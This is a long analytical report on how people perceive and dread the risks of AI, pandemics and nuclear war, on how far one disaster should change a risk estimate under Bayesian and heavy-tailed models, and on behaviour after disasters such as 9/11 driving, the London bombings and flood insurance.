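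Russian and Western governments were also making fewer nuclear threats by May, so some of the drop in perceived probability was probably justified. The study can't show that the headlines caused the drop. A survey that mixed worry with probability would have hidden the different ways they changed. Women and older people perceived more risk at the start and changed their minds less, so a change in who answers a survey could look like a change in opinion.

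Surveys that include all three risks tend to bundle them with others. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, each participant answered the same questions about the severity of one of five categories of global risk and how far they would tolerate it. Nuclear war was in the geopolitical category, pandemics were in the societal one and AI was in the technological one, so the ratings aren't specific to any of the three. In *Perceptions of control over different causes of death*, 1,463 people rated their control over chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks at 12 out of 100, the lowest of any cause, compared with 89 for drugs. Because the question combined four kinds of weapon, this rating doesn't distinguish nuclear from biological risk.

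*The End of the World*, a research proposal from Oregon Research Institute, comes closer to what a funder needs. It covers public responses to AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other catastrophic risks, including whether people think action is worth what it would take away from other global problems. That question matters because people can dread all three risks and still not want to spend more on any of them.

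### When the scales don't group as expected

Even identical questions may not give comparable dread scores. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) used nine psychometric measures in three American datasets on COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines for each. Under the usual model, the measures would form the same two groups for all four subjects. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences always grouped together, as did being unknown to the public and being unknown to scientists. But for two of the four subjects, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third group.

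This matters when researchers average several scales into one dread score, because their choice of scales can change which risk scores higher. Suppose people give disease A a 5 for catastrophic impact, dread and fatality, but a 2 for lack of control and involuntary exposure. They give disease B a 4 on the first three scales and a 6 on the other two. A scores higher, by 5 to 4, if the average includes only the first three scales, but B scores higher, by 4.8 to 3.8, if it includes all five.

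*Credible Threat* found a similar problem when comparing coronavirus with climate change. The two usual dimensions fit the data only when the researchers used just the few items most typical of each. People who expected the effects of climate change to come later tended to think science understood it less well, while those who expected later effects from coronavirus tended to think science understood it better. Delay therefore seems to mean something different for each risk, and including it in a "known risk" score would push the two scores in different directions.

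These results don't refute the early maps, partly because they come from a different kind of correlation. The early studies compared hazards, testing whether those that seem catastrophic also tend to seem uncontrollable. A study of COVID-19 alone has to compare people, testing whether those who find the disease more catastrophic also find it less controllable. Either pattern can hold without the other. For an office comparing AI, pandemics and nuclear war, the safest course is to report each scale separately, or at least to use only the three scales that grouped together for both diseases and both vaccines. The office would still have to check that those three also group together for AI and nuclear war.

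### Is dread an error?

Slovic argued in 1987 that lay people sometimes lack facts, but that their idea of risk includes legitimate concerns that experts leave out. Two hazards may kill the same number of people each year, yet one may endanger people who never agreed to the risk, or kill all its victims at once. Wanting to spend more on reducing that hazard is not necessarily a mistake.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more suspicious of dread. In "Probability Neglect" (2002), he argued that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. Some of his main evidence came from an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, who asked participants how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The typical answer was $1 for a 1 percent chance and $18 for a 99 percent chance. When the threat was a painful electric shock, the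 answers were $7 and $10, so a 99-fold increase in probability raised the amount people would pay by less than half.

That is good evidence that people respond weakly to probability when they are frightened, although the choices were hypothetical and the stakes small. It doesn't show that they pay too much. The $7 may be too high, but the $10 could just as well be too low for someone who really hates shocks.

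The psychometric studies can't show whether Slovic or Sunstein is right, because people who weigh catastrophic potential carefully and people who are simply frightened would both rate nuclear power high on both dread and risk. To tell the two groups apart, a researcher would have to change the probability and see whether the ratings change, as Rottenstreich and Hsee did using prices instead of ratings.

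*Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'* proposes that dread is an evolved response that helped people deal with uncertain and deadly hazards. Dread can still be a poor guide to modern budgets, even if it was useful for most of human history. The paper's introduction cites public fear of terrorism as a cause of substantial overinvestment at the expense of needs such as education and healthcare.

Of the values Slovic defends, catastrophic potential is easiest to justify when the outcome is a global catastrophe. Counting yearly deaths works well for cars, but it gives zero for nuclear war in every year since 1945. A one in a thousand yearly chance of a billion deaths averages a million deaths a year, but even that average ignores whether the deaths happen all at once. A billion deaths at once could destroy the governments and hospitals that survivors would need, so they may well be worse than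 the same number spread over a thousand years. An office should include this additional harm in its estimate of severity. If it then gives the risk extra weight because people dread it, it will count the same harm twice.

Consent also matters, but it does less to distinguish the three risks, because hardly anyone agreed to be exposed to any of them. It matters more when comparing biological risks, because a laboratory that does dangerous experiments exposes people who had no say, while nobody imposes a natural epidemic on the public. This is a good argument for regulating the laboratory or making it pay for insurance, but a weaker one for moving a foundation's money from nuclear to biological risk.

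Lack of control is the easiest rating to misuse, because a funder can learn very little from a high rating about what the next grant would achieve. In the Basel Risk Norms, people rated whether the individual exposed to a risk can control it. Almost no individual can do anything about a nuclear war, but a foundation may be able to pay for better crisis communication between governments.

Sunstein's warning about probability neglect matters more here because all three catastrophes could kill an enormous number of people. When they seem about equally horrifying, it is easy to ignore differences in probability. If one risk is ten times as likely as another and they are otherwise equal, funders should probably not treat them alike when making their next grant. But avoiding probability neglect does not mean dismissing unlikely risks. Someone who feels no dread of AI may make the opposite mistake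 and treat a 1 percent chance as zero.

People can also misjudge these risks when they aren't afraid. Humanity has to survive every existential risk, so if the risks are independent, its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. If there are two risks, with survival chances of 50 and 90 percent, the overall chance is 45 percent. Raising the 50 to 55 brings the total to 49.5 percent, while raising the 90 to 95 brings it to only 47.5 percent. If the same money would add five points to either chance, it should go to the risk that humanity is less likely to survive. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (2025) found, in experiments with 2,072 participants, that people responded sensibly to how much investment would reduce a risk, but gave too little to the risks with the lowest chance of survival. The error persisted even when the researchers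 framed the problem in terms of survival.

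## How much one disaster should change an estimate

After board members give a probability separately from how worried they are, someone still has to judge whether the probability moved too far. An increase in the annual estimate from 1 to 3 percent after the Congo outbreak could reflect panic or sound reasoning. To tell which, an analyst needs to know the estimate from before the disaster and roughly how much evidence supported it.

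### Adding one event to the record

In the Poisson model, the simplest model of rare disasters, disasters happen one at a time, independently, and at a constant average yearly rate. Nobody knows this rate, λ (lambda), so the analyst starts with a gamma distribution over its possible values, called the prior. The prior has two settings, *a* and *b*. In effect, the analyst claims to know as much as someone who had seen *a* disasters in *b* years. The best estimate of the yearly rate is then *a*/*b*.

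Suppose t more years pass and n disasters happen. The new estimate is

(a + n) / (b + t)

Updating the estimate adds the new disasters to the imagined ones and the new years to the imagined years. The prior gives each possible rate λ a weight proportional to λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ), and the chance of n disasters in t years at that rate is proportional to λ^n · e^(−tλ). By Bayes' rule, the updated weight is proportional to their product, λ^(a+n−1) · e^(−(b+t)λ). This is another gamma distribution, with a + n in place of a and b + t in place of b.

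Suppose two analysts both start with an estimate of a 1 percent chance of disaster per year, but one has a weak prior and the other a strong one. Both then see one disaster in five years.

| | Weak prior (a = 1, b = 100) | Strong prior (a = 5, b = 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/100 = 1% | 5/500 = 1% |
| After five years with one disaster | 2/105 = 1.9% | 6/505 = 1.2% |
| After 20 further quiet years | 2/125 = 1.6% | 6/525 = 1.1% |
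| After 95 further quiet years | 2/200 = 1% | 6/600 = 1% |

The disaster nearly doubles the first analyst's estimate and raises the second's by less than a fifth. Both changes are right given what each analyst knew beforehand. A board that raises its estimate to 3 percent has overreacted, unless it started with even less evidence than the first analyst or learned more than the fact that a disaster had happened.

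After that, the estimates fall slowly. Both analysts need 95 more quiet years to get back to 1 percent, because they expected one disaster a century from the start. If a board raises its estimate to 1.9 percent and returns to 1 percent after five quiet years, it has treated those five years as if they were 95. It probably forgot the disaster, and yearly flood-insurance sales can be used to check whether households show the same pattern.

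Few people can say what their b is, so it is easier to ask how many quiet years would make them halve their estimate. That number is b, because a/(b + t) is half of a/b when t equals b. The office should write down the answer before a disaster, as it should with the estimate itself.

### Fukushima under four models

How much one disaster changes an estimate depends heavily on the assumption of a constant rate. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, estimated the rate of core melts just before and just after the 2011 Fukushima accident. They counted Fukushima as one accident, added it to nine earlier ones, and divided the total by reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). They applied four models to the same history.

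| Model | Core melts per 10,000 reactor-years, 2010 | Same, 2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, no prior | 6.2 | 6.7 | up 8% |
| Constant rate, gamma prior from an official 1990 study | 4.1 | 4.4 | up 8% |
| Rate that falls steadily over time | 0.10 | 0.32 | 3.3 times |
| Older accidents count for less | 0.44 | 19.5 | 44 times |

The constant-rate models treat an experimental reactor from 1959 as evidence about a modern one, so going from nine accidents to ten barely changes their estimates. The other two models account for decades of safety improvements, so their 2010 estimates are much lower and a new accident raises them more.

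Escobar Rangel and Lévêque preferred the last model because a statistical test rejected the assumption that accidents in different years are independent. In that model, a and b both shrink by about 19 percent each year before the new data are added, so a ten-year-old accident has about an eighth of its original weight. But the 44-fold jump is hard to believe, because the 2011 figure implies nearly one core melt a year for a world fleet of 433 reactors, and there had been ten in the previous half-century. The paper's abstract gives a tenfold increase. A threefold to tenfold rise seems easier to defend than a rise of 8 percent or 44-fold.

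Discounting old evidence also makes an estimate fall faster in quiet years. If the analyst with the weak prior discounted at the same rate, the estimate would drop from 1.9 to 1 percent in about 14 quiet years rather than 95. So a fairly quick return to the starting point can be justified, but only if the world is changing fast enough to make old evidence less relevant. Anyone who argues for such a return should be able to name the change, such as a new vaccine or a rebuilt sea wall.

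### When a larger change is right

The formula uses only the fact that a disaster happened. People often also learn why it happened, which can justify a much larger update.

Slovic's 1987 article on risk perception uses the example of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody but led to stricter regulation, stronger opposition to nuclear power and enormous costs for the industry. Slovic explained this by the accident's high signal value. A small accident in a poorly understood technology may be a warning that worse is coming, whereas people can learn little from a train crash that kills many, because they already understand trains.

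Slovic described how people interpret accidents, and people can see a signal where there is none. A signal justifies a larger update when it is evidence against the model behind the old estimate. Reactors are a good example because two respectable methods give very different estimates. *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) compared them for a fleet of 400 reactors. Past events imply one major accident every 25 years, while engineers' models of how reactors fail imply one every 2,500 years.

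Suppose an office gives the engineers' figure a 90 percent chance of being right and the historical figure 10 percent. Its estimate is then about 0.44 percent a year. A major accident the next year is 100 times more likely if the historical figure is right than if the engineers' figure is. If one happens, the office has probably been trusting the wrong model. By Bayes' rule, the historical figure's chance of being right rises from 10 to 92 percent, and the office's estimate rises to 3.7 percent a year, more than eight times what it was.

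A disaster can also expose a mechanism that analysts had left out. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque point out that scientists had documented waves more than ten metres high in the Fukushima area by the 1980s, so the one that followed the magnitude 9 earthquake was less of a freak event than it seems. The plant's operator ignored this evidence, and so did a regulator that had come under the industry's influence. Other countries may also have weak regulators and plants on hazardous sites, so the accident was evidence about many reactors.

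One test of how much a disaster should change a risk estimate is whether a competent analyst would have listed its mechanism the year before. Any such list would have included an Ebola outbreak in Congo, even one caused by a strain without a vaccine. On what is known so far, the 2026 outbreak therefore mostly adds one more event to the count. Evidence of a new mechanism, such as the virus starting to spread through the air, would justify a larger change. There are no AI catastrophes to count, so nearly every justified change to an estimate of AI risk has to come from learning about mechanisms.

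### Disasters of very unequal size

The gamma-Poisson formula also leaves out the size of each disaster. This matters because the sizes of epidemics, wars and terrorist attacks are heavy-tailed, meaning that most of these events are small and a few are so large that they account for much of the total harm.

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) asked whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an outlier. Those attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest attack. Clauset and Woodard fitted their models to a database of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, after removing the 11 September attacks. A power law fitted the death tolls well among attacks that killed at least ten people. Under that law, the chance that such an attack kills at least x people is about (x/10)^(−1.4).

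Doubling the death toll therefore cuts the chance to 38 percent of what it was, however large the toll already is. For at least 3,000 deaths, the formula gives a chance of about one in 2,900 per attack. Across 1,000 such attacks, the chance that at least one is that large is about 29 percent. If attack sizes fell off exponentially with the same average, 35 deaths, the chance for each attack would be below one in 10^50.

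Clauset and Woodard's own estimates ranged from 11 to 35 percent because they allowed for other heavy-tailed curves and for uncertainty in the fit. Anyone who had used a heavy-tailed curve in 2000 had little reason to revise it after the September 11 attacks, but anyone who had used an exponential curve should have discarded it.

Clauset and Woodard (2014), in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, suggested that counting much smaller events can help estimate the chance of the largest ones. This works only if the same process produces both small and large events. For AI incidents, there is no obvious reason why chatbot errors and loss of control should follow the same statistical distribution.

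Death tolls from epidemics are even more unequal. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for roughly two fifths of all the deaths, and including it raises the mean by about 60 percent, from about 3 million. Adding the Congo outbreak, with some 6,000 deaths, would lower the mean slightly.

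Cirillo and Taleb argued that the tail is heavy enough to make the average infinite if nothing limited the size of an epidemic. World population limits it, so they transformed the data to remove that ceiling, fitted the tail, and transformed the result back. This gave a mean of 7 million, which suggests that the historical average is too low because the worst possible epidemics have not happened yet.

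Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, objected that a log-normal distribution, which always has a finite mean, explains the same data equally well. Corral drew 72 artificial epidemics from a log-normal distribution and got the same patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite mean. The power law held only for the 21 epidemics that killed more than about 350,000 people, and its exponent changed with the cut-off.

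Corral is probably right that 72 data points can't settle the shape of the tail. But a log-normal with Corral's fitted values, leaving out tolls larger than the world's population, has a mean of about 11 million deaths, which is higher than Cirillo and Taleb's figure. Whichever shape is right, a disaster that breaks the record for its class can justify a large change in expected deaths even when the estimated frequency barely changes. The 2026 outbreak has not broken even the Ebola record, set by the West African epidemic of 2014–2016, which killed more than 11,000 people.

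### Evidence from one risk about another

An Ebola outbreak can be evidence about how governments behave in an emergency, but not about whether AI systems will pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Suppose an analyst estimates a 4 percent chance that someone builds a dangerous AI system within ten years, and a 50 percent chance that governments then fail to contain it, for an overall risk of 2 percent. If governments respond to Ebola more slowly than the analyst expected, the analyst might raise the second estimate to 55 percent, which would raise the overall risk to 2.2 percent. The change should be small because health ministries would not handle an AI emergency.

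Good news about one risk can also change estimates for another. If governments finish the pandemic treaty because of Ebola, that is some evidence that a disaster can push them to agree. It is weaker evidence that they would agree on AI, because companies earn money from AI and not from viruses.

A disaster's lessons about governments often apply to all three risks. An office that becomes more pessimistic about governments should raise all three estimates, but the best split of its budget may barely change. The split should change only if government failure matters more for one risk than for the others.

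### Choosing what to count

Before using the formula, the analyst has to choose a reference class, which determines the events counted in n. This choice can affect the estimate more than the disaster itself. *Global health 2050* lists at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks between the 1918 influenza and COVID-19, all far less deadly than COVID-19. Counting all eight events gives a rate of almost 8 percent a year from 1918 to 2020, while counting only the 1918 influenza and COVID-19 gives about 2 percent.

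The same report treats Ebola and similar fevers separately because their geographical range has been limited. An office that used the report's list of pandemics would not count the Congo outbreak in n, and its estimate would fall slightly in 2026. If it used Cirillo and Taleb's class instead, it would add one epidemic to 72. Neither choice supports a large increase in the estimated frequency of pandemics.

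The estimate also depends on the period an analyst uses. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, found that the yearly probability of an epidemic as intense as that of 1918 ranged from 0.27 to 1.75 percent at different times since 1600. They put the current chance of experiencing a pandemic similar to COVID-19 in one's lifetime at about 38 percent, and thought this could double in the coming decades as more diseases jump from animals to people. An analyst who averages over four centuries will miss such a trend, but the last 20 years alone contain very few events to estimate from.

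Even the number of accidents at one site is debatable. Two months after Fukushima, a French newspaper article counted four reactor explosions, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, in 14,000 reactor-years. Multiplying that rate by Europe's 143 reactors and 30 years gave an expected 1.22 accidents. Under a Poisson model, that means a 70 percent chance of at least one accident in Europe, but the article concluded that one was certain. If Fukushima counts as one accident, the chance drops to 46 percent. Rose and Sweeting, in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, also discuss whether accidents at the same site are independent. The three explosions at Fukushima clearly weren't, because the same tsunami hit all three reactors.

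A broader class of events supplies more data, but the data are less relevant. In *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014) chose core melts as a compromise between using only Chernobyl and Fukushima and using a list of 67 accidents of many kinds. They compared three definitions and found that including less serious accidents breaks the assumption that accidents are independent. The sensible course is to choose two or three classes before a disaster and report the result for each.

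It is even harder to judge how much a near miss should change an estimate. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) lists computer malfunctions, power failures, navigation errors and a bomber crash among the causes of nuclear close calls. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) reports 1,152 false alarms of nuclear attack between 1977 and 1984, or 144 a year. The risk of war from these alarms was about 14 percent a year if each had a one in 1,000 chance of starting one, but about 0.014 percent if each had a one in a million chance.

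Counting more near misses barely changes the estimated risk of nuclear war if nobody knows how close each one came. Suppose there have been ten in 80 years and none led to war. A standard rule puts the chance that the next one leads to war at 1/(k + 2), where k is the number that ended safely, which gives one in 12. Multiplying by the yearly rate of near misses, 10/80, gives a risk of war of about 1.0 percent a year. With 100 near misses, the same calculation gives 1.2 percent. Each near miss is evidence that such incidents are common, which raises the estimate, but also that they usually end safely, which lowers it by nearly as much.

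Details of a particular case can change the estimate. On 5 October 1960, the American warning system indicated with 99.9 percent certainty that the country was under attack, because a radar in Greenland had picked up an echo from the Moon. The estimate should fall if an investigation finds that several independent checks would have caught an error like this, and rise if the only safeguard was one sceptical officer. People in the near-miss experiments also seemed to need this detail before they could treat a lucky escape as a warning.

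### Catastrophes that leave no observers

The historical record cannot include a disaster that would have left nobody to record it, such as an eruption that wiped out humanity's ancestors. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the record therefore understates the risk of such disasters.

In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, retold here with 1,000 imaginary planets, each planet has a 50 percent chance of a huge volcanic eruption in some long period, and intelligent life has a 10 percent chance of surviving one. Eruptions strike 500 planets and leave survivors on 50. The other 500 are untouched, so 550 planets still have people on them. Of those 550, 50 planets, or 9 percent, have an eruption in their past, although the true chance was 50 percent. The researchers concluded that people relying on their own planet's history would underestimate the risk by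 a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero.

Ćirković and colleagues applied the argument mainly to natural risks that scientists estimate from traces on Earth, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Evidence from beyond Earth reduces the problem, and astronomers can look for asteroids directly with telescopes. They thought it was generally difficult to learn about human-made risks from deep history, so even if their argument is right, a funder could not use their factor to correct an estimate of AI risk.

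Thomas (2024) argued in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that even estimates of volcanic eruption rates need no correction. Survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but their survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, and Thomas argued that these two effects cancel.

A numerical example shows the cancellation. Suppose people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, and the true chance per period is either 50 percent or 9 percent (one in 11). Among survivors, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if the chance is 50 percent, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues had in mind. But surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 9 percent. Together, the two effects favour 9 percent by about 72 to one, exactly as one head in 11 tosses of a biased coin would.

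Thomas also imagined a Martian who studies Earth's history and whose existence never depended on Earth's volcanoes. Only the Martian could have discovered a fatal eruption, but the Martian and the Earthling have the same facts about what happened, so they should reach the same estimate. Thomas acknowledges that this step is open to dispute, because philosophers disagree about what people may infer from their own existence. The objection still seems strong, because anyone who wants to keep the correction has to explain why the two estimates should differ.

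The dispute matters less for nuclear war than it may appear, because most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors to record them. An office can therefore treat the 81 years since 1945 as ordinary evidence, though not very strong evidence. Even if the risk had been 1 percent every year, the chance of getting through all 81 years without a nuclear war would have been 44 percent.

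## What people, firms and governments did after disasters

To tell whether anyone overreacted to a disaster, an office needs to know how much behaviour changed, as well as how much the disaster should have changed estimates of the risk. Economists and psychologists have measured changes in behaviour after terrorist attacks, floods, hurricanes and the Fukushima accident. They can count road deaths or insurance policies quite accurately, but they have to estimate how many there would have been without the disaster, and most disputes are about that estimate.

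### Driving after 11 September 2001

Americans flew less after the September 11 attacks. Airline passenger miles were 20 percent lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, 17 percent lower in November and 12 percent lower in December. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer suspected that some of the people who avoided flying had driven instead and died on the road. Driving about 12 miles carries the same risk of death as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles.

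Gigerenzer's *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004) gave a first estimate of the extra road deaths after the attacks. According to Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*, 353 more people died in car crashes from October to December 2001 than the average for the same months of 1996 to 2000.

Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, extended the count of extra fatal road crashes after September 11 to a year. The first eight months of 2001 averaged nine more fatal crashes a month than 1996–2000, so Gigerenzer added nine to each month's five-year average and counted only the crashes above that. There were 317 in the last three months of 2001 and 1,188 in the next nine. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, these 1,505 crashes come to 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 on the four planes.

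The surplus averaged about 125 crashes a month, or roughly 4 percent. In the five earlier years, the largest departure from each calendar month's average was typically about 115 crashes, so an average month after the attacks was only slightly outside the normal range. The fact that all 12 months were above the baseline is stronger evidence of an increase.

Gigerenzer also had to show that people drove more. Miles driven grew by 0.9 percent in the first eight months of 2001, compared with a year earlier, and by about 3 percent in the 12 months from October 2001. On rural interstate highways, where much long-distance driving happens, growth rose from 1 percent to 5.2 percent in the last three months of 2001. Growth on all roads was only 0.5 percent from October 2002 to March 2003. Gigerenzer concluded that driving had returned to normal at the same time as fatal crashes.

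That conclusion is doubtful, because the comparison was with months when people were already driving more. If driving had returned to its old trend, it would have been about 1 percent lower than in those months. On these figures, people kept up most of the extra driving after the extra deaths had stopped, which weakens the case that the driving caused the deaths.

Estimates of the total vary with the baseline. Sivak and Flannagan used the trend from January to August 2001 and estimated 1,018 extra deaths in three months, nearly three times Gigerenzer's figure. But most of their increase was on local roads, and pedestrians and cyclists made up a disproportionate share of it. Neither is what one would expect if people were driving instead of flying. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, who allowed for weather, road conditions and other factors, estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001 and as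 many as 2,300 in all. They attributed only 185 of the 327 to extra miles driven.

Su, Tran and colleagues, in *Driving under the influence (of stress)*, found no significant national increase in miles driven or deaths after the September 11 attacks. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019), which reviews the dispute, explains that American driving grew by an average of 2.91 percent a year from 1970 to 2004, so growth of 2.9 percent in late 2001 was ordinary. Su and colleagues did find more deaths in the Northeast, where traffic citations involving alcohol or drugs also rose but driving did not rise significantly. They suggested that stress made people near the attacks drive badly. If so, the additional deaths had little to do with people choosing to drive instead of fly.

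Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer answered in 2012 with data for each state. In the last three months of 2001, monthly driving per inhabitant was 27.2 miles higher than a year earlier, compared with a usual increase of 9.9 miles for those months. The increase was largest in states with a lot of highway per inhabitant and, to a lesser extent, in states close to New York. Deaths rose more where driving rose more, with a correlation of 0.42. They also pointed out that the test of national mileage by Su and colleagues had used only nine data points, which gave it a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured. Stress may still have mattered, because deaths per mile rose by 4.2 percent nationally and by 10.7 percent in the Northeast.

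*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, a reply to the 2004 paper, raised a more basic objection, the ecological fallacy, which is inferring what individuals did from totals for a group. Suppose that 1,000 frightened travellers drove and all arrived safely, while commuters who never fly had more crashes because they were upset. The national totals for flying, driving and deaths could be the same as if the travellers themselves had crashed. State data reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Records of individual crashes are better evidence, and Ayton and colleagues cite an analysis in which fatal crashes involving out-of-state drivers rose more than those involving local ones. This is consistent with people driving instead of flying, but it doesn't identify which drivers would otherwise have flown.

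Even people who did switch from flying to driving may not have been afraid. Schneier on Security's *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (2013) quotes an essay that attributes the switch to the delays and costs of new airport security, and cites an estimate that these cause 500 or more extra road deaths a year. A traveller who drives to avoid a long queue hasn't misjudged the risk of hijacking. Any overreaction would then be by the government that imposed the delays. Something similar may have happened in Britain after the Hatfield rail crash of October 2000, when the regulator slowed trains and, some people argued, pushed frustrated passengers onto more dangerous roads.

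By the 12-mile comparison, a 600-mile drive is roughly 50 times as dangerous as the flight it replaces, so frightened travelers choosing only by the risk of death would have had to believe that flying had become 50 times as dangerous. That belief was not unreasonable in September 2001, because the hijackers had used a new method and nobody knew how many more of them there were. Fourteen weeks later, someone tried to blow up another American airliner. By the following summer, the belief was much harder to defend. Some drivers probably overreacted, but nobody has established how many, or how many of them died.

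### Bombings in Madrid and London

On 11 March 2004, bombs on four trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Spaniards took fewer trains for about two months, but road traffic and road deaths also fell. Gigerenzer suggested that this was because Spain had less of a car culture than the United States, better public transport and decades of experience with terrorism. The first explanation has some support, since Spain had 586 registered cars per 1,000 people in 2004, compared with 808 in the United States in 2001.

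The London bombings of 7 July 2005 killed 52 people on three underground trains and a bus. Ayton and colleagues forecast normal travel by fitting a separate trend to each four-week period of the year, then compared the forecasts with actual travel. In the 36 weeks after the bombings, passengers made 55.6 million fewer underground journeys than expected, a drop of 7.1 percent. A survey of cyclists on main roads counted 10.6 percent more than expected. In the second half of 2005, 1,604 cyclists were hurt or killed, compared with a forecast of 1,390, while car casualties did not rise.

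The 214 extra casualties include minor injuries, and the evidence for them is not very strong. Cycling casualties were already 35 above the forecast in the first half of the year. In the test comparing the two halves, chance alone would produce so large a difference about 3 percent of the time, but the test did not account for the uncertainty in the forecasts. However, no other cause, such as airport queues, was obvious, and people still avoided the underground after it was back to full service by 4 August.

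Cycling would have been safer than taking the underground only if attacks like 7 July happened more than about once every four months. Ayton and colleagues cite 2004 figures of 152.7 deaths per billion bicycle trips and 9.44 per billion underground trips, a difference of about 143. With 789 million underground journeys forecast for those 36 weeks, bombs would have had to kill about 113 passengers for the two to be equally dangerous.

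Two weeks after the first bombings, four more men tried and failed to set off bombs on three underground trains and a bus. Londoners had decent grounds in late July to expect an attack every few months, but much weaker grounds by the following spring, after months without another attack. Ayton and colleagues acknowledge that calling the switch to cycling a mistake depends partly on hindsight. They also ask why anyone who thought cycling was good for their health would wait for a terrorist attack to take it up.

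Experience may reduce such reactions. During the wave of attacks in Israel that began in 2000, foreign tourists' hotel stays fell sharply while Israelis' own stays hardly fell. Israelis had been out in public many times without being attacked, and may have learned from it. But foreigners can easily holiday elsewhere, and a hotel stay adds little danger for people who already live in the area, so the difference may have nothing to do with dread. None of these travel studies measured dread directly. The laboratory evidence is also weaker than it was, because Klein and colleagues (2018) got a contrary result when they repeated work from the Rottenstreich and Hsee paper that Sunstein had relied on.

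### Flood insurance after a flood

Insurance sales are easier to interpret than travel, because a household has to decide every year whether to pay. American home insurance excludes flood damage, so owners who want flood cover buy a separate policy through a federal programme. A recent flood does not change the price of that policy, so a price change can't explain a rise in sales after a flood.

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance policies across the United States from 1990 to 2007. The study compared each community with itself in the year before a flood, adjusting for whatever else was happening in its state each year. The number of policies per person was 8 percent above its pre-flood level in the year of the flood and peaked at 9 percent above it the year after, so a town with 100 policies would have gone to 109. The increase then shrank steadily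 and was no longer detectable after nine years. The initial rise was about the same whether the flood damage cost a little or a lot, which suggests that people were revising their estimate of the chance of a flood, not of the likely damage.

Insurance purchases also rose in communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had. The increase was about 3 percent, a third of the increase in flooded places, and it lasted five or six years. Some television markets are so large that Gallagher could separate the effect of being near a flood from the effect of seeing it on local news. The one centred on Minneapolis, for example, stretches more than 400 miles. Within a market, the increase did not depend on distance from the flood, or on whether the flooded county had a history of flooding similar to the viewer's own, although a flood in a similar place might be expected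 to be more informative. This is some of the best evidence that coverage can change what people do. Pachur, by contrast, found that coverage did little to explain how often people thought various deaths occur.

### Learning with forgetting

Gallagher tested whether sensible learning could produce the rise and fall. In the standard model, a homeowner who has records for *t* years, with floods in *S* of them, estimates the yearly chance of a flood as

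(S + α) / (t + α + β)

where α and β describe the homeowner's belief before seeing any records. It is the same idea as adding one event to a count of disasters, except that each year either has a flood or doesn't.

The model with forgetting gives older records less weight, as one of the Fukushima models did. Last year's record has weight δ, the one before it δ², and so on, with δ below 1. *S* and *t* become weighted totals.

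In this example, one of two identical towns floods. Before the flood, the estimated chance of flooding is 10 percent a year in both towns, with α = 1 and β = 9. In the version without forgetting, each town has 50 years of records and five floods. In the version with forgetting, δ is 0.8, a value chosen for illustration, so a long record counts as only five years and the weighted number of floods starts at 0.5.

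| | Flooded town | Other town | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forgetting, year of the flood | 11.5% | 9.8% | 17% |
| No forgetting, after nine more quiet years | 10.0% | 8.6% | 17% |
| Forgetting, year of the flood | 16.0% | 9.3% | 71% |
| Forgetting, after nine more quiet years | 7.9% | 7.0% | 13% |

Without forgetting, both estimates drift down, but the flooded town's stays 17 percent higher. With forgetting, a large gap opens and then mostly closes, which is much closer to the pattern in the insurance data. Gallagher found that the standard model could not match both the size of the jump and the speed of the decline. Among the versions that fitted acceptably, the best always had δ below 1.

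What looks like forgetting could instead result from people moving, since newcomers may know nothing about floods that happened before they arrived. Gallagher calculated that 5.5 percent of a typical county's residents were new each year, and built a version of the model in which people count only the floods they have lived through. Many variants of it also fitted the data acceptably without assuming that memories fade. The direct evidence on newcomers is mixed. Insurance take-up fell back faster in communities whose population was growing, but counties where many people moved in showed no larger response to a flood. The data are also consistent with the availability heuristic.

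A 9 percent rise in policies can't be compared directly with a 17 percent rise in the estimated chance of a flood, because nobody knows how strongly purchases respond to beliefs, so the jump alone doesn't prove overreaction. The decline is more suspicious, unless the risk has changed. Gallagher assumed that it was constant from 1958 to 2007, but a warming climate or new building may have changed it in some places.

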